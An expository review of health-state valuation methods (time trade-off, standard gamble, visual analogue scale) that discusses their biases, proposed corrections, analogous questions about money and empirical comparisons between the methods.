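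Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, measured time preference in 150 people in Britain. They asked each person to compare two twenty-year lives, one with good health first and moderate problems afterwards, and the other with the two health states swapped. They then moved the time of the change until the person found both lives equally good. If that happens at eight years, the first eight years matter as much to the person as the last twelve. Someone who values T years at T^0.7 would reach this point at about 7.4 years.

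About 83% of respondents valued earlier years more. Correcting their answers for this changed the values of the better states very little. In one half of the sample, the value of a state with moderate problems in all five areas rose from 0.53 to 0.55. The value of the worst state fell from −0.34 to −0.92, but individual results varied so widely that the average is not very reliable. The other half had vividly imagined their lives in ten and twenty years before answering, which was meant to make them take the future more seriously, but they discounted it just as much.

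EuroQol is looking for methods that avoid the problem. Devlin, Xie and colleagues (2025) mention new choice experiments that include length of life and allow for time preference. Yu, Roudijk and colleagues (2026) applied such methods to the children's version of the EQ-5D in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods*.

### Loss aversion and scale compatibility

Two other habits push the score up. One is giving losses more weight than gains. A respondent who starts from the idea of ten years in the state has to give up years to gain health. Suppose the state's true utility is 0.8 and all years count the same. Choosing T healthy years instead gains 0.2 for each of those years and loses 10 − T years worth 0.8 each. The gain equals the loss when 0.2 × T = 0.8 × (10 − T), which gives T = 8 and the correct score of 0.8. If losses count double, the equation becomes 0.2 × T = 1.6 × (10 − T),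 so T rises to about 8.9 years and the score to 0.89.

Asking the question the other way round reverses this effect. The interviewer can fix eight years of full health and ask how many years in the state would be as good. The respondent now starts from full health, so they lose health and gain years. A life of T years in the state adds T − 8 years and lowers the quality of every year by 0.2. If losses count double, the gain matches the loss when T − 8 = 0.4 × T, so the respondent asks for 13.3 years, and the score is 8/13.3, or 0.60. A person with the same preferences can therefore score 0.89 or 0.60, depending on which life the interviewer fixes.

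Scale compatibility raises the score in both versions, because respondents answer in years each time. Extra attention to years makes people reluctant to give them up in the usual question. In the reversed question, it makes extra years in the state more attractive, so people ask for fewer of them, which also raises the score. Reversing the question is therefore a way to tell the two habits apart. Probability weighting has no effect, because the task has no probabilities.

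The table shows how far the errors from concavity and loss aversion cancel for a respondent whose true utility is 0.80.

| What affects the answer | Healthy years named | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| Later years count for less (G = T^0.7) | 7.3 | 0.73 |
| Losses count double | 8.9 | 0.89 |
| Both | 8.5 | 0.85 |

An analyst who corrected the last answer for concavity alone would move it from 0.85 to 0.89, further from the truth. Bleichrodt therefore warns against adjusting the time trade-off for discounting alone. In an experiment he ran with Magnus Johannesson, the scores agreed best with people's other choices when the researchers assumed a discount rate of about zero. He takes this as tentative evidence that the errors roughly offset each other.

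Later work has corrected for both errors, person by person. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured the loss aversion, probability weighting and concavity of 99 students and adjusted each student's answers. After the adjustment, the time trade-off and the standard gamble no longer gave significantly different utilities. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, corrected individual answers to the composite question from 150 members of the Dutch public. The correction mostly lowered the scores, and respondents also lowered their own scores when given the chance to revise them, so the upward errors were larger in that sample. Some respondents valued later years more than earlier ones, which would have left less downward error to offset the upward errors.

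Both corrections depend on what people take as their reference point. The 2019 study assumed that this was the life in poor health, and reported that no known experiment had tested the assumption for the time trade-off. For the lead-time question, the 2022 study had to consider two possible reference points, all twenty years of Life B or only its ten healthy years, and these give different corrections to the same answer.

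### People who will not trade

Some respondents give up no time, so the state scores 1, as it does when people refuse any risk in a standard gamble. Such answers made up 8% of the total in the study by Lang and colleagues, and they are usual for mild states. At least half of the people in Rotterdam gave up nothing to avoid slight difficulty in walking, or to avoid slight anxiety combined with slight difficulty in washing and dressing. According to these people's answers, a treatment that cured either problem would produce no QALYs.

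People may refuse to trade any time for several reasons, which call for different remedies. A person who would trade two months but not six cannot say so if the smallest step is six months, and a finer scale would help. A loss-averse person may refuse a small trade that would otherwise be worth making. Others may think it wrong to give up any of their life, or may be thinking of people who depend on them, in which case their answers do not measure how bad the state is. Lang and colleagues found little support for the last two explanations. Parents scored the states about the same as people without children, and religious respondents gave up slightly more time than others, though the sample included only 46 of them.

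The average depends on whether the analyst includes people who refuse to trade. If 8 people in 100 refuse and the other 92 average 0.50, the group's average is 0.54 with the refusals and 0.50 without them. An analyst who drops the refusals assumes that these people misunderstood or rejected the task, but some of them may not mind the condition much.

### The same question about money

A literal translation to money would be to ask people how many years on a full income are as good as ten years on half of it. Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017), in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, asked people similar questions, trading income against years of life or quality of life. The estimates were plausible only after the researchers cut off the highest and lowest 5%, and they varied considerably with the procedure. The question hardly makes sense for a company, because the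 method needs a life that the respondent can shorten and an end that is worth zero. A company has no natural lifespan, and its owners keep whatever is left when it closes.

A more natural version trades a larger sum later against a smaller sum now. Suppose a manager finds $5,000 today exactly as good as $10,000 in five years. If D is the weight the manager puts on anything five years away, then

u(5,000) = D × u(10,000).

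This is one equation with two unknowns. If the utility of money is a straight line, D is 0.5, which is a discount rate of about 15% a year. If utility is the square root of money, D is 0.71, and the rate is about 7%. The same answer could therefore come from an impatient manager with a straight-line utility or a more patient one with a concave utility. The time trade-off in health has the same problem, which researchers deal with by assuming that G is a straight line.

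One way to separate the utility curve from the discount rate is to measure the curve with gambles, then use it to estimate the rate. Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Elisabet Rutström did this in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (2008) with 253 Danish adults, who chose between lotteries and between earlier and later payments. They estimated a discount rate of about 25% a year when they treated utility as a straight line, and about 10% when they used the concave curve from the lottery choices.

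That calculation assumes that people use the same curve for waiting as for risk. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Han Bleichrodt, Olivier L'Haridon and Corina Paraschiv tested this in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?* (2013) by measuring both curves in the same people. The curve for risk was more bent than the curve for time, and the two were uncorrelated. People were loss averse in both settings, though more so with risk. These results count against the single curve Bleichrodt used in 2002, at least for money. If they are right, the Danish estimate of 10% is too low, because the curve behind it is too concave for choices about time. More importantly for anyone choosing between risky projects, a curve drawn from questions about waiting would understate how much people dislike risk.

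### Why a firm's patience comes from the market

A company that can borrow and lend has little reason to base its money decisions on how its managers feel about waiting. The economist Irving Fisher explained why in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). Suppose the company can borrow or lend at 8% a year, and a customer is certain to pay it $10,000 in five years. It could borrow $6,806 today and repay the loan in full with the customer's payment. A manager who sold the claim for $5,000 because five years seemed a long time would cost the owners $1,806. The company doesn't need to base its decisions on the owners' patience either, because owners who want to spend sooner can sell some shares or borrow against them, and those who prefer to wait can reinvest.

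Companies therefore usually discount future cash at a rate taken from the capital market, such as the yield on bonds or the return that shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Managers who do this will value any certain payment five years away at 68% of its face value, whether it is $10,000 or $10 million. An analyst who put those answers into the equation above, with the market's discount rate, would get a straight utility line. The same managers might pay a great deal to avoid an even chance of losing $10 million, but their answers about time would not show this.

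The argument is weaker for a firm that cannot borrow on reasonable terms, or whose owners have most of their wealth in it and no easy way to sell. Its managers may have good reason to take $5,000 now. Their answers then depend on their patience, the shape of their curve and how short of cash the firm is, so the equation has three unknowns instead of two.

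## The visual analogue scale

On a visual analogue scale, people mark where each health state belongs on a line that runs from the worst health they can imagine to the best. They don't have to accept a risk of death, as in a standard gamble, or give up years of life, as in a time trade-off. Researchers treat the distances between marks as measures of how strongly people prefer one state to another. If someone puts asthma halfway between blindness and full health, going from blindness to asthma should matter as much to them as going from asthma to full health.

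The method is quick and cheap, and it can be done by post. McCabe and Stevens (2004), in *Visual Analogue Scales*, argue that health economists should stop using it to value health, but note that more than 90% of people typically complete such surveys. Gudex, Dolan and colleagues, in *Health state valuations from the general public using the visual analogue scale*, used 3,395 interviews with a representative sample of British adults.

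### From marks to numbers

Wittrup-Jensen, Lauridsen and Pedersen (2008), in *Assessment of the Visual Analogue Scale (VAS) as a Valuation Method*, analysed a Danish postal survey. Each page showed a scale from 0 to 100 with descriptions of health states in boxes on either side. Respondents imagined spending a year in each state and drew a line from its box to a point on the scale. They also marked where they would put death.

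People seldom put death at exactly 0 or full health at exactly 100, so the researchers have to rescale the marks:

value = (mark for the state − mark for dead) / (mark for full health − mark for dead)

Suppose a person marks full health at 95, asthma at 65 and dead at 5. Asthma then has a value of 60/90, or 0.67. A state that the person marks at 2 has a value of −3/90, or −0.03, because it is worse than being dead. Every value depends on the mark for dead. If the same person had marked dead at 25 and left asthma at 65, asthma would have a value of 40/70, or 0.57.

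In Denmark, the average value was 0.79 for some problems with usual activities, 0.61 for some problems with washing or dressing, and −0.06 for the worst state in the questionnaire. The researchers dropped 507 of the 1,686 respondents (30%) because their answers were unusable, including 354 who left out the mark for dead or for full health. Older people were more likely to be dropped.

### Why economists doubt that the marks are utilities

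One objection to the scale is that respondents can move a mark from 70 to 90 without giving anything up, so an economist cannot tell how much the difference matters to them. *A review of the use of health status measures in economic evaluation* (1999), which the British health service commissioned, recommended valuing health only with the standard gamble or the time trade-off.

The other objection is that the task involves no risk. Parkin and Devlin (2004), in *Is there a case for using Visual Analogue Scale valuations*, illustrate the problem with a person who values having some problems with walking at 0.90, and a much worse state, in which they could not wash, dress or do their usual activities, at 0.02. A treatment would cure the walking problem with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the person in the much worse state. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902, slightly more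 than the 0.90 for staying untreated, but many people would refuse it. Their marks may correctly describe how much they prefer one state to another, but they don't measure how much they dislike risk.

On this view, the marks come from a value function, not a utility function. Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997) point out in *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations* that this can be tested. Once dead is set to 0 and full health to 1, a value function has only one number for each state, so a person should give a state the same value whatever other states are on the page.

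### How the other states change a rating

Bleichrodt and Johannesson asked 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam to rate six descriptions of life with back pain or rheumatism on a scale from immediate death to full health. Four of the descriptions, A to D, were the same for everyone, and the other two differed between two randomly chosen groups. The table gives the average ratings in order.

| Place | First group | Second group |
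|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: 0.92 | C: 0.93 |
| 2 | A: 0.83 | A: 0.83 |
| 3 | E: 0.75 | **B: 0.71** |
| 4 | **B: 0.62** | H: 0.58 |
| 5 | F: 0.58 | G: 0.56 |
| 6 | D: 0.40 | D: 0.41 |

State B involved frequent light to moderate pain and some difficulty at work. Its rating was about 0.10 higher in the second group, where it ranked above three states instead of two. Curing it for ten years would produce 3.8 QALYs by the first group's ratings and 2.9 by the second group's. The ratings of A, C and D, whose ranks did not change, were almost identical. The two groups also gave similar answers to standard gambles about state B, so they probably felt much the same about it.

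The students seem to have spread the states out over the line. If they had spaced them evenly between the best and the worst, state B would have been at 0.61 in the first group and 0.72 in the second, almost exactly where they put it. An earlier American experiment found no significant effect of this kind, but it had only 17 people in each group. Bleichrodt and Johannesson calculate that an experiment with groups of that size would miss a difference of 0.10 about half the time.

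The psychologist Allen Parducci had described this habit in his range-frequency model. A rating is a compromise between the state's true position between the worst and best items shown and its place in the ranking:

rating = w × true position + (1 − w) × place in the ranking

Both positions run from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best, and w is the weight on the true position. Suppose w is one half and a state's true position is 0.5. If the state comes fourth of six, its place in the ranking is 0.4 and its rating is 0.45. If it comes third, its rating is 0.55. An analyst who knows w can recover the true position from either rating. Parkin and Devlin report that Alan Schwartz made this kind of correction to Bleichrodt and Johannesson's data in 1998, and that the inconsistency disappeared.

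People also avoid the ends of the line. In *Visual analog scales* (2001), George Torrance, David Feeny and William Furlong found this near the top of the scale and corrected for it. If people are reluctant to put a mild condition close to full health, its rating will be too low, and a cure will seem to produce more QALYs than it does. McCabe and Stevens object that nobody knows whether an analyst can correct for spreading and end avoidance in sequence, since the two may interact.

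Equal distances on the line may not mean equal improvements to the people who use it. *Comparing increments in utility of health* describes interviews with 170 people in Britain, some of whom compared two moves up the scale. For students, moving from 0.75 to 1 was on average only as good as moving from 0.5 to 0.66. If the scale measured strength of preference, it would have been as good as moving from 0.5 to 0.75. Members of the public had no clear preference between moves of 0.25 from different starting points, but with larger moves they too preferred the one that started lower.

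### Converting ratings into utilities

If ratings measured value correctly, an analyst could add the person's attitude to risk afterwards. James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin worked out the theory in 1982. They wrote utility as a function of value, u = f(v), and used the term "relative risk attitude" for what f expresses. If f is a straight line, a person's caution comes entirely from the shape of the value function. If f is concave, the person also dislikes risk itself.

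Torrance had already proposed a formula for health in 1976. He compared average ratings with average standard-gamble utilities and found that a power curve fitted well:

1 − utility = (1 − rating)^b

The curve passes through 0 and 1, and b = 1 leaves ratings unchanged. With b = 2, a rating of 0.6 becomes a utility of 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. A researcher who trusted the formula could collect ratings cheaply for hundreds of states and calculate the utilities from them.

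Bleichrodt and Johannesson fitted this formula to their students' individual answers. The exponent ranged from 1.59 to 2.68, depending on the health state, the number of years and the group. A rating of 0.5 becomes a utility of 0.67 with the lowest exponent and 0.84 with the highest, so the same ten-year cure could be worth 3.3 or 1.6 QALYs.

Distorted ratings could have caused the instability, in which case correcting them first should help. Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee (2001) tested this in *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion*. They found that Parducci's model might remove the effect of the other states, but the corrected ratings still had no stable relationship to standard-gamble utilities. They concluded that there were no grounds for converting one into the other. Standard-gamble answers contain errors of their own, so even perfect ratings might not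 correspond to them.

By 2001 Torrance, Feeny and Furlong had also abandoned the idea of a single curve for all studies. They proposed fitting a new curve in each study, which still requires standard gambles for some states. McCabe and Stevens add that other formulas often fit better than the power curve. They think the work of correcting and converting ratings outweighs the ease of collecting them.

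The Danish researchers tried to convert ratings into time trade-off scores instead. A power curve did not bring the two closer together, but the range-frequency correction gave an almost perfect fit. This result is more encouraging and makes some sense, because neither method involves risk and so the conversion does not have to add a risk attitude. However, it comes from one national data set, and Wittrup-Jensen and colleagues still recommend converted ratings only as a last resort.

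### The case for keeping ratings

Parkin and Devlin (2006) argue that economists have dismissed ratings too quickly, and that choice separates ratings from other methods less clearly than it seems. Respondents in a standard gamble do not make real choices either, but only state what they would do. Shoppers make choices every day but almost never look for a point of indifference. People who rate several states at once also have to weigh one problem against another, for instance when deciding whether moderate pain is worse than some difficulty with housework.

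In answer to the point about risk, Parkin and Devlin doubt that an individual's dislike of risk should count when a health service is deciding for many people. If the service offers the treatment in the walking example to 1,000 people, about 900 will recover and about 100 will end up in the much worse state. Each patient faces a gamble, but the service can predict the overall mixture of results fairly well. Parkin and Devlin also note that early writers on QALYs spoke of weights that a health minister might set, not of patients' utilities.

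This argument has some force against the standard gamble, although a health service may still care that 100 people do badly. It does not address the problem with state B, whose value depended on the other states in the questionnaire. For that problem, Parkin and Devlin rely on the corrections and reply that researchers have not searched as hard for similar faults in the rival methods.

McCabe and Stevens think that a ranking provides all the reliable information in the ratings. Brazier and McCabe (2007), replying to *Is there a case for using visual analogue scale valuations in CUA*, conceded in their title that there is a case, but asked what ratings add to "ordinal data", meaning a ranking. Their question has some weight because the students' ratings followed the ranking so closely in the experiment with state B.

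### Rating money and finding the halfway sum

A manager can rate sums of money on a line in the same way, but the list of sums may then determine the curve. Suppose she spaces the sums evenly along the line, whatever they are. If the list is $0, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, then $20,000 gets a value of 0.2 and the curve is a straight line. If the list is $0, $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $50,000 and $100,000, the same $20,000 gets 0.6 and the curve is steeply concave.

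Midvalue splitting avoids the list. The adviser asks the manager which sum is halfway in worth between $0 and $100,000, meaning that going from $0 to this sum is as big an improvement as going from this sum to $100,000. If the manager says $40,000, then v(40,000) = 0.5. The adviser then asks the same question about the ranges below and above $40,000. If the manager names $15,000 and $68,000, their values are 0.25 and 0.75. As a check, the manager should also find $40,000 halfway in worth between $15,000 and $68,000.

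These answers give a value function, which can't be used directly for gambles. Suppose the manager would accept a sure $30,000 in place of an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. The average payoff is $50,000, so her risk premium is $20,000. Her value function explains $10,000 of this, because the gamble's expected value on that function is 0.5, the same as the value of a sure $40,000. The other $10,000 comes from her relative risk attitude.

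One gamble is enough to estimate that attitude if it has a simple form. Dyer and Sarin's constant relative risk aversion uses

f(v) = (1 − e^(−cv)) / (1 − e^(−c))

where a larger c means more dislike of risk. With straight lines between the points on her curve, $30,000 has a value of 0.4, so f(0.4) must be 0.5, which gives c = 0.82. The adviser can now predict her answers to other gambles. For an even chance of $68,000 or nothing, the value function alone gives a certainty equivalent of $27,500, and adding the relative risk attitude lowers it to about $22,000.

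### Do people have one curve for money or two?

The extra step matters only if value and utility differ. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) compared them in 47 French economics students. Starting from 5,000 francs (about $830), the researchers used the students' choices between gambles to find six further sums, each higher than the last by the same amount of utility. This method gives the right sums even if people misjudge probabilities. The students then built a second series without gambles, each time naming the sum that improved on the previous one as much as the first sum had improved on 5,000 francs.

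At the sixth step, the average amount was 26,810 francs in the choices and 30,161 francs by introspection. The difference was not statistically significant at any step, and both curves were slightly concave.

The researchers also asked 34 of the students for certainty equivalents. On average, these students valued a two-thirds chance of their top sum and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs at 13,329 francs. Under expected utility, this amount has a utility of 0.67, but on the choice-based curve about 18,000 francs had that utility. The disagreement disappeared when the researchers replaced the chance of two thirds with 0.51, the weight that people had typically given it in earlier experiments. Probability weighting would therefore explain why riskless and risky curves often seem to differ. If the manager treats an even chance as 0.4, her value function predicts $30,000 without a separate dislike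 of risk.

With only 47 participants, the study could not establish a difference of 12% at the top, but that difference could be real. The sums of money were imaginary. The introspective series began with a step taken from the choices, which may have made the two sets of results more alike. The agreement was shown only for averages, because individual answers were too noisy to test. It does not extend to choices about waiting, for which later work by Abdellaoui and others found a different curve.

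Klimack, Kloeber and colleagues (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes*, which studied a decision with several goals and no money at stake. They found that value and utility were not equivalent. An S-shaped curve worked best of the five types of formula for turning one into the other. Relative risk aversion was not constant, so the formula with c would not have fitted.

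Probability weighting could produce an S-shape even in people who have a single curve for both value and utility. As in the standard gamble, it makes high probability equivalents too high and low ones too low, so the measured utilities, plotted against value, fall below the diagonal at the bottom and above it at the top. The 2015 result is therefore compatible with a single curve, unless the S-shape remains after correcting for probability weighting.

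## How far the three methods disagree

If the errors described so far are real, standard gamble scores should usually be too high, time trade-off scores could be wrong in either direction, and visual analogue ratings should depend on which other states are listed. Researchers can measure how far the methods disagree by asking the same people to value the same health states with two or all three of them.

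### The same people, different scores

In *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods* (1997), Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel had 104 Dutch students, most of them studying medicine, value 13 states from the EQ-5D questionnaire. The students rated the states in one session and did the gambles and time trade-offs ten days later. To keep the three scales alike, the researchers replaced death with the worst imaginable health in every task, so 0 in these results means the worst imaginable health rather than death.

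| State | Gamble | Time trade-off | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems with mobility | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Moderate pain and moderate anxiety | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Severe problems with mobility, some with self-care and usual activities | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Severe problems with everything except mood | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Average of all 13 states | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The average gamble score was about 0.04 above the average time trade-off score, but ratings were far below both. All three methods put the states in nearly the same order. Agreement was much weaker for individual students. The correlation between their gamble and time trade-off scores for the same state was 0.69 on average, and the correlation between ratings and either of the other two was below 0.25. A student's rating of a state was therefore a poor guide to how many years that student would give up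 to avoid it.

Krabbe and colleagues found that a power curve converted average time trade-off scores into average ratings very accurately, and they took this as support for using converted ratings. But a time trade-off score of 0.80 corresponds to a rating of 0.49 on their curve and 0.63 on Torrance's 1976 curve.

A British experiment gave a different order. *Valuing health states* (Dolan, Gudex and colleagues, 1996) compared two versions of the gamble and two of the time trade-off, and *Issues in the Valuation of Health Outcomes* (Dolan, 1997) gives the full scores. The researchers interviewed 335 members of the public. Each person rated six states on a visual analogue scale and then valued them by one version of the gamble and one of the time trade-off. Each method had a version with props, in which the interviewer used a board and moved back and forth between high and low offers, and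 a version without, in which people filled in a booklet that listed all the possible answers at once. The table gives median scores for four of the states.

| State | Gamble, board | Gamble, booklet | Time trade-off, board | Time trade-off, booklet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems with mobility | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Moderate pain and moderate anxiety | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
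| Extreme pain, with some problems in mobility, usual activities and mood | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Extreme problems with everything | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

With boards, the time trade-off gave clearly higher scores than the gamble for the three mildest states, the opposite of what most researchers report. It gave clearly lower scores only for the worst state. Replacing the board with a booklet raised the median gamble score by as much as 0.25, whereas scores from the two booklets never differed by more than 0.10. Dolan suspects that people read the booklets from the top of the page, where the best outcomes were, and stopped too early. The gamble with a board gave scores close to the ratings over much of the scale, unlike the gambles in Rotterdam.

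These gaps can change medical advice. Dolan cites a 1984 study by Leighton Read and colleagues on treating coronary artery disease. Using ratings instead of gamble scores changed the recommended treatment for 60% of patients.

### What the pooled studies show

In *Health Utility Bias*, Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010) combined 27 studies from 1976 to 2004 in which the same people rated health states and also valued them by gamble, time trade-off or both. Nineteen studies (2,206 respondents) compared ratings with time trade-offs, and sixteen (1,318 respondents) compared ratings with gambles. They included only studies in which all respondents valued the same described states, considered them better than death and, in the time trade-off, imagined living in them for more than five years.

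The researchers used ratings as the common yardstick, although they do not consider ratings accurate. The states listed on the page can raise a rating in one study and lower it in another, so the average error should shrink towards zero over many studies. The errors in gambles and time trade-offs come from lasting habits, such as loss aversion, so averaging should not remove them.

For each study, the researchers subtracted the other method's average score from the average rating and divided this by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. Most studies had not published that standard deviation, so the researchers estimated it from correlations found elsewhere.

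| Comparison | Pooled difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating minus time trade-off | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| Rating minus gamble | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.19 |
| Rating minus gamble corrected for probability weighting | −0.09 | −0.13 to −0.05 |
| Rating minus gamble corrected for weighting and loss aversion | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

The pooled differences are in standard deviations, not units of utility. If the difference between a person's two scores for a state typically has a standard deviation of 0.30, a pooled difference of −0.23 means that ratings are about 0.07 below gamble scores, and one of 0.04 means that they are about 0.01 above time trade-off scores.

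Across 19 studies, Doctor and colleagues found no tendency for ratings to fall below time trade-off scores, although an influential 1989 review had concluded that they do and most researchers still thought so. In one of the 19, the Rotterdam experiment, ratings were 0.25 below time trade-off scores, so in some of the others they must have been above them. Doctor and colleagues warn that their result does not make the two methods interchangeable within a single study.

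Ratings have a weakness as a yardstick, because some of their errors may not average out. If people generally avoid the top of the scale, as Torrance, Feeny and Furlong found, ratings of mild states will be consistently too low, and so will any time trade-off scores that match them.

The correction of the gambles is also rougher than the last row of the table suggests, because Doctor and colleagues corrected each study's average instead of each person's answer. Suppose one person answers 0.50 and another 0.90. The correction turns these into 0.29 and 0.65, which average 0.47, but it turns the average answer, 0.70, into 0.42. Doctor and colleagues consider the problem small because the averages in most studies had small standard errors. However, the size of the problem depends on how much individual answers vary, and a larger sample reduces the standard error without reducing that variation.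 For most states, correcting each answer separately would give somewhat higher gamble scores than the table implies.

A newer analysis, *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026), also found small average gaps but poor individual agreement. It collected 12 studies of the difference between each person's two scores. Across eight comparisons of the time trade-off with a gamble or a rating, the pooled difference was −0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.02. Yet nine of the 12 studies reported poor agreement or none between the time trade-off and the methods they compared it with, which included questionnaires. If half the respondents score a state at 0.9 by one method and 0.7 by the other, and the other half do the reverse, the average difference is zero even though each person's two scores differ by 0.2. Pooling six comparisons with gambles and two with ratings could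 also hide a gap if time trade-off scores fell between gamble and rating scores.

### Two explanations of the gap between gambles and time trade-offs

The older explanation assumes that people obey expected utility, so their standard gamble scores are correct. It attributes the whole gap to the curvature of their utility for length of life, which makes time trade-off scores too low. If this is right, an analyst could close the gap by measuring how each person values length of life and adjusting that person's time trade-off score. Andrew Martin and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for 199 patients with cardiovascular disease in a study published in 2000.

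Bleichrodt (2002) attributes the difference between standard gamble and time trade-off scores to probability weighting, loss aversion and scale compatibility, as well as the curvature of utility for length of life. On this account, standard gamble scores are mostly too high, while the errors in time trade-off scores may cancel out.

Only the second explanation is consistent with the experiments in which time trade-off scores fitted people's preferences better than gamble scores. It can also fit the British interviews, in which the time trade-off gave higher scores than the gamble for mild states. Curvature alone could produce that result only if people valued later years more than earlier ones.

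The second explanation is harder to refute because it leaves open whether the upward or the downward errors in the time trade-off are larger. It is therefore consistent with a score that is too high, too low or about right. Testing it properly requires measuring each error separately.

### Correcting one answer

van Osch (2007), in *The construction of health state utilities*, reprints a 2004 study with Peter Wakker, Wilbert van den Hout and Anne Stiggelbout that attempted this. The researchers used formulas from prospect theory, which combines probability weighting with loss aversion. The weight on a probability p is

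w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where g is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Losses also count 2.25 times as much as gains. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had estimated these numbers in 1992 from gambles over money.

Take a person who says that a 0.85 chance of full health, with a 0.15 risk of death, is exactly as good as living with arthritis. By the formula, this person treats the 0.85 chance of a gain as 0.65 and the 0.15 chance of a loss as 0.22. If arthritis is the reference point and has utility U, a cure is a gain of 1 − U and death a loss of U, so

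0.65 × (1 − U) = 2.25 × 0.22 × U

which gives U = 0.57. If the person instead starts from death, every outcome is a gain and the utility is simply the weight on 0.85. If the person starts from full health, every outcome is a loss and the utility is 1 − 0.22.

| Reference point | Corrected utility | QALYs from a ten-year cure |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Full health (all losses) | 0.78 | 2.2 |
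| Death (all gains) | 0.65 | 3.5 |
| Arthritis (gains and losses) | 0.57 | 4.3 |

The size of the correction thus depends mostly on the person's reference point, which nobody observes. The researchers favour arthritis as the reference point, because the gamble keeps it fixed and the instructions asked people to imagine it as their current condition.

The researchers applied the corrections to 43 healthy people who had valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis by both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. Uncorrected gamble scores were clearly higher than time trade-off scores. Correcting for losses alone made little difference. After correcting for gains alone, the two methods no longer differed significantly. The mixed correction, which the researchers favour, lowered the gamble scores below the time trade-off scores.

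### Do the time trade-off's errors cancel?

Doctor and colleagues take the match between pooled ratings and time trade-off scores as a sign that the time trade-off's errors largely cancel. The 2004 study suggests that they do not. Its respondents also answered questions about 50-50 gambles on length of life, which the researchers used to estimate how much less each person valued later years. Correcting the time trade-off scores for this barely changed the averages. Van Osch argues that time trade-off scores must be too high, though less so than gamble scores, because there is so little downward error to offset the upward errors from loss aversion and scale compatibility.

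Allowing for probability weighting makes this argument stronger. The researchers analysed the gambles on length of life as if people obeyed expected utility, and found that the median person valued T years at T^0.8. But by the weighting formula above, people treat an even chance of a gain as about 0.42. Part of their caution about the gambles would then come from how they weight probabilities, and the median curve would be roughly straight, leaving no downward error. However, van Osch notes that earlier experiments with similarly long durations found no loss aversion, so the upward error may also be small.

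In the Dutch study of 2022, corrections mostly lowered time trade-off scores, which is consistent with van Osch. Curvature varies from sample to sample, so errors that cancel in one group may not cancel in another.

Scale compatibility remains the hardest error to measure. In *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, Lipman and Pachur asked 167 British respondents to value four conditions online by both methods, and looked for signs of the error in what people paid attention to. They hid each piece of information in a box that opened when clicked, and recorded how long each box stayed open.

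| Condition | Time trade-off | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Wheelchair use | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Arthritis | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Depression | 0.51 | 0.56 |

In the time trade-off, people divided their attention about equally between years and health. In the gamble, they spent less time looking at years and more looking at health and probabilities. People who looked longer at years in the time trade-off gave slightly higher scores, as did those who looked longer at probabilities in the gamble. Scale compatibility predicts the first pattern and is consistent with the second. The correlations were only 0.14 and 0.08, and they do not establish that attention caused the scores, since a person who is unwilling to give up years may look at them longer for that reason.

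The gaps in this experiment were small, between 0.02 and 0.05. The software asked the questions in random order, so respondents could not see a search closing in on a number. Hiding the search reduced the distortion of probabilities in the Murcia experiment and may have done so here.

### How well the answers repeat

Dolan's team interviewed 110 of their respondents again after 6 to 16 weeks. Among those who reported no important event in the meantime, such as a serious illness, the correlation between first and second scores was 0.83 for the time trade-off with a board, 0.74 for the gamble with a booklet, 0.63 for the gamble with a board and 0.55 for the time trade-off with a booklet. The time trade-off was therefore the most stable of the four combinations when done with a board and the least stable when done with a booklet, but each figure comes from only 25 to 37 people.

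A correlation would not reveal a general shift in scores, because it stays at 1 if everyone's second score is 0.1 lower. Dolan checked for such a shift and found no significant change in the median score of any state among these people. The time trade-off with a board also left the fewest states without a score, 0.8% compared with 5.3% for the gamble with a board. For these reasons, the team chose the time trade-off with a board for the national survey that produced the British values of the 1990s.

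Krabbe and colleagues measured reliability differently, as the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between health states rather than from differences between students or random error. Ratings were the most reliable, at 0.77, followed by the time trade-off at 0.65 and the gamble at 0.58. The students were also asked how much of a monthly budget they would permanently give up to be healthy again, and this question was the least reliable, at 0.49. When two states differed by a single step on one aspect of health, students offered more to escape the milder one in about half the cases.

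Reliable ratings are not necessarily correct. A researcher who always used the same list of states would get very stable ratings and would never notice how much the list affected them.

### What would count as a right answer

Many early studies checked a method by comparing it with the standard gamble. Dolan objects that once the gamble is no longer treated as the benchmark, agreement between methods proves very little, since both may be wrong. Disagreement shows that at least one method is wrong or that they measure different things, but it doesn't show which one to trust. Doctor and colleagues assume that all methods should give the same utility, partly because a cost-effectiveness analysis can use only one number for each health state.

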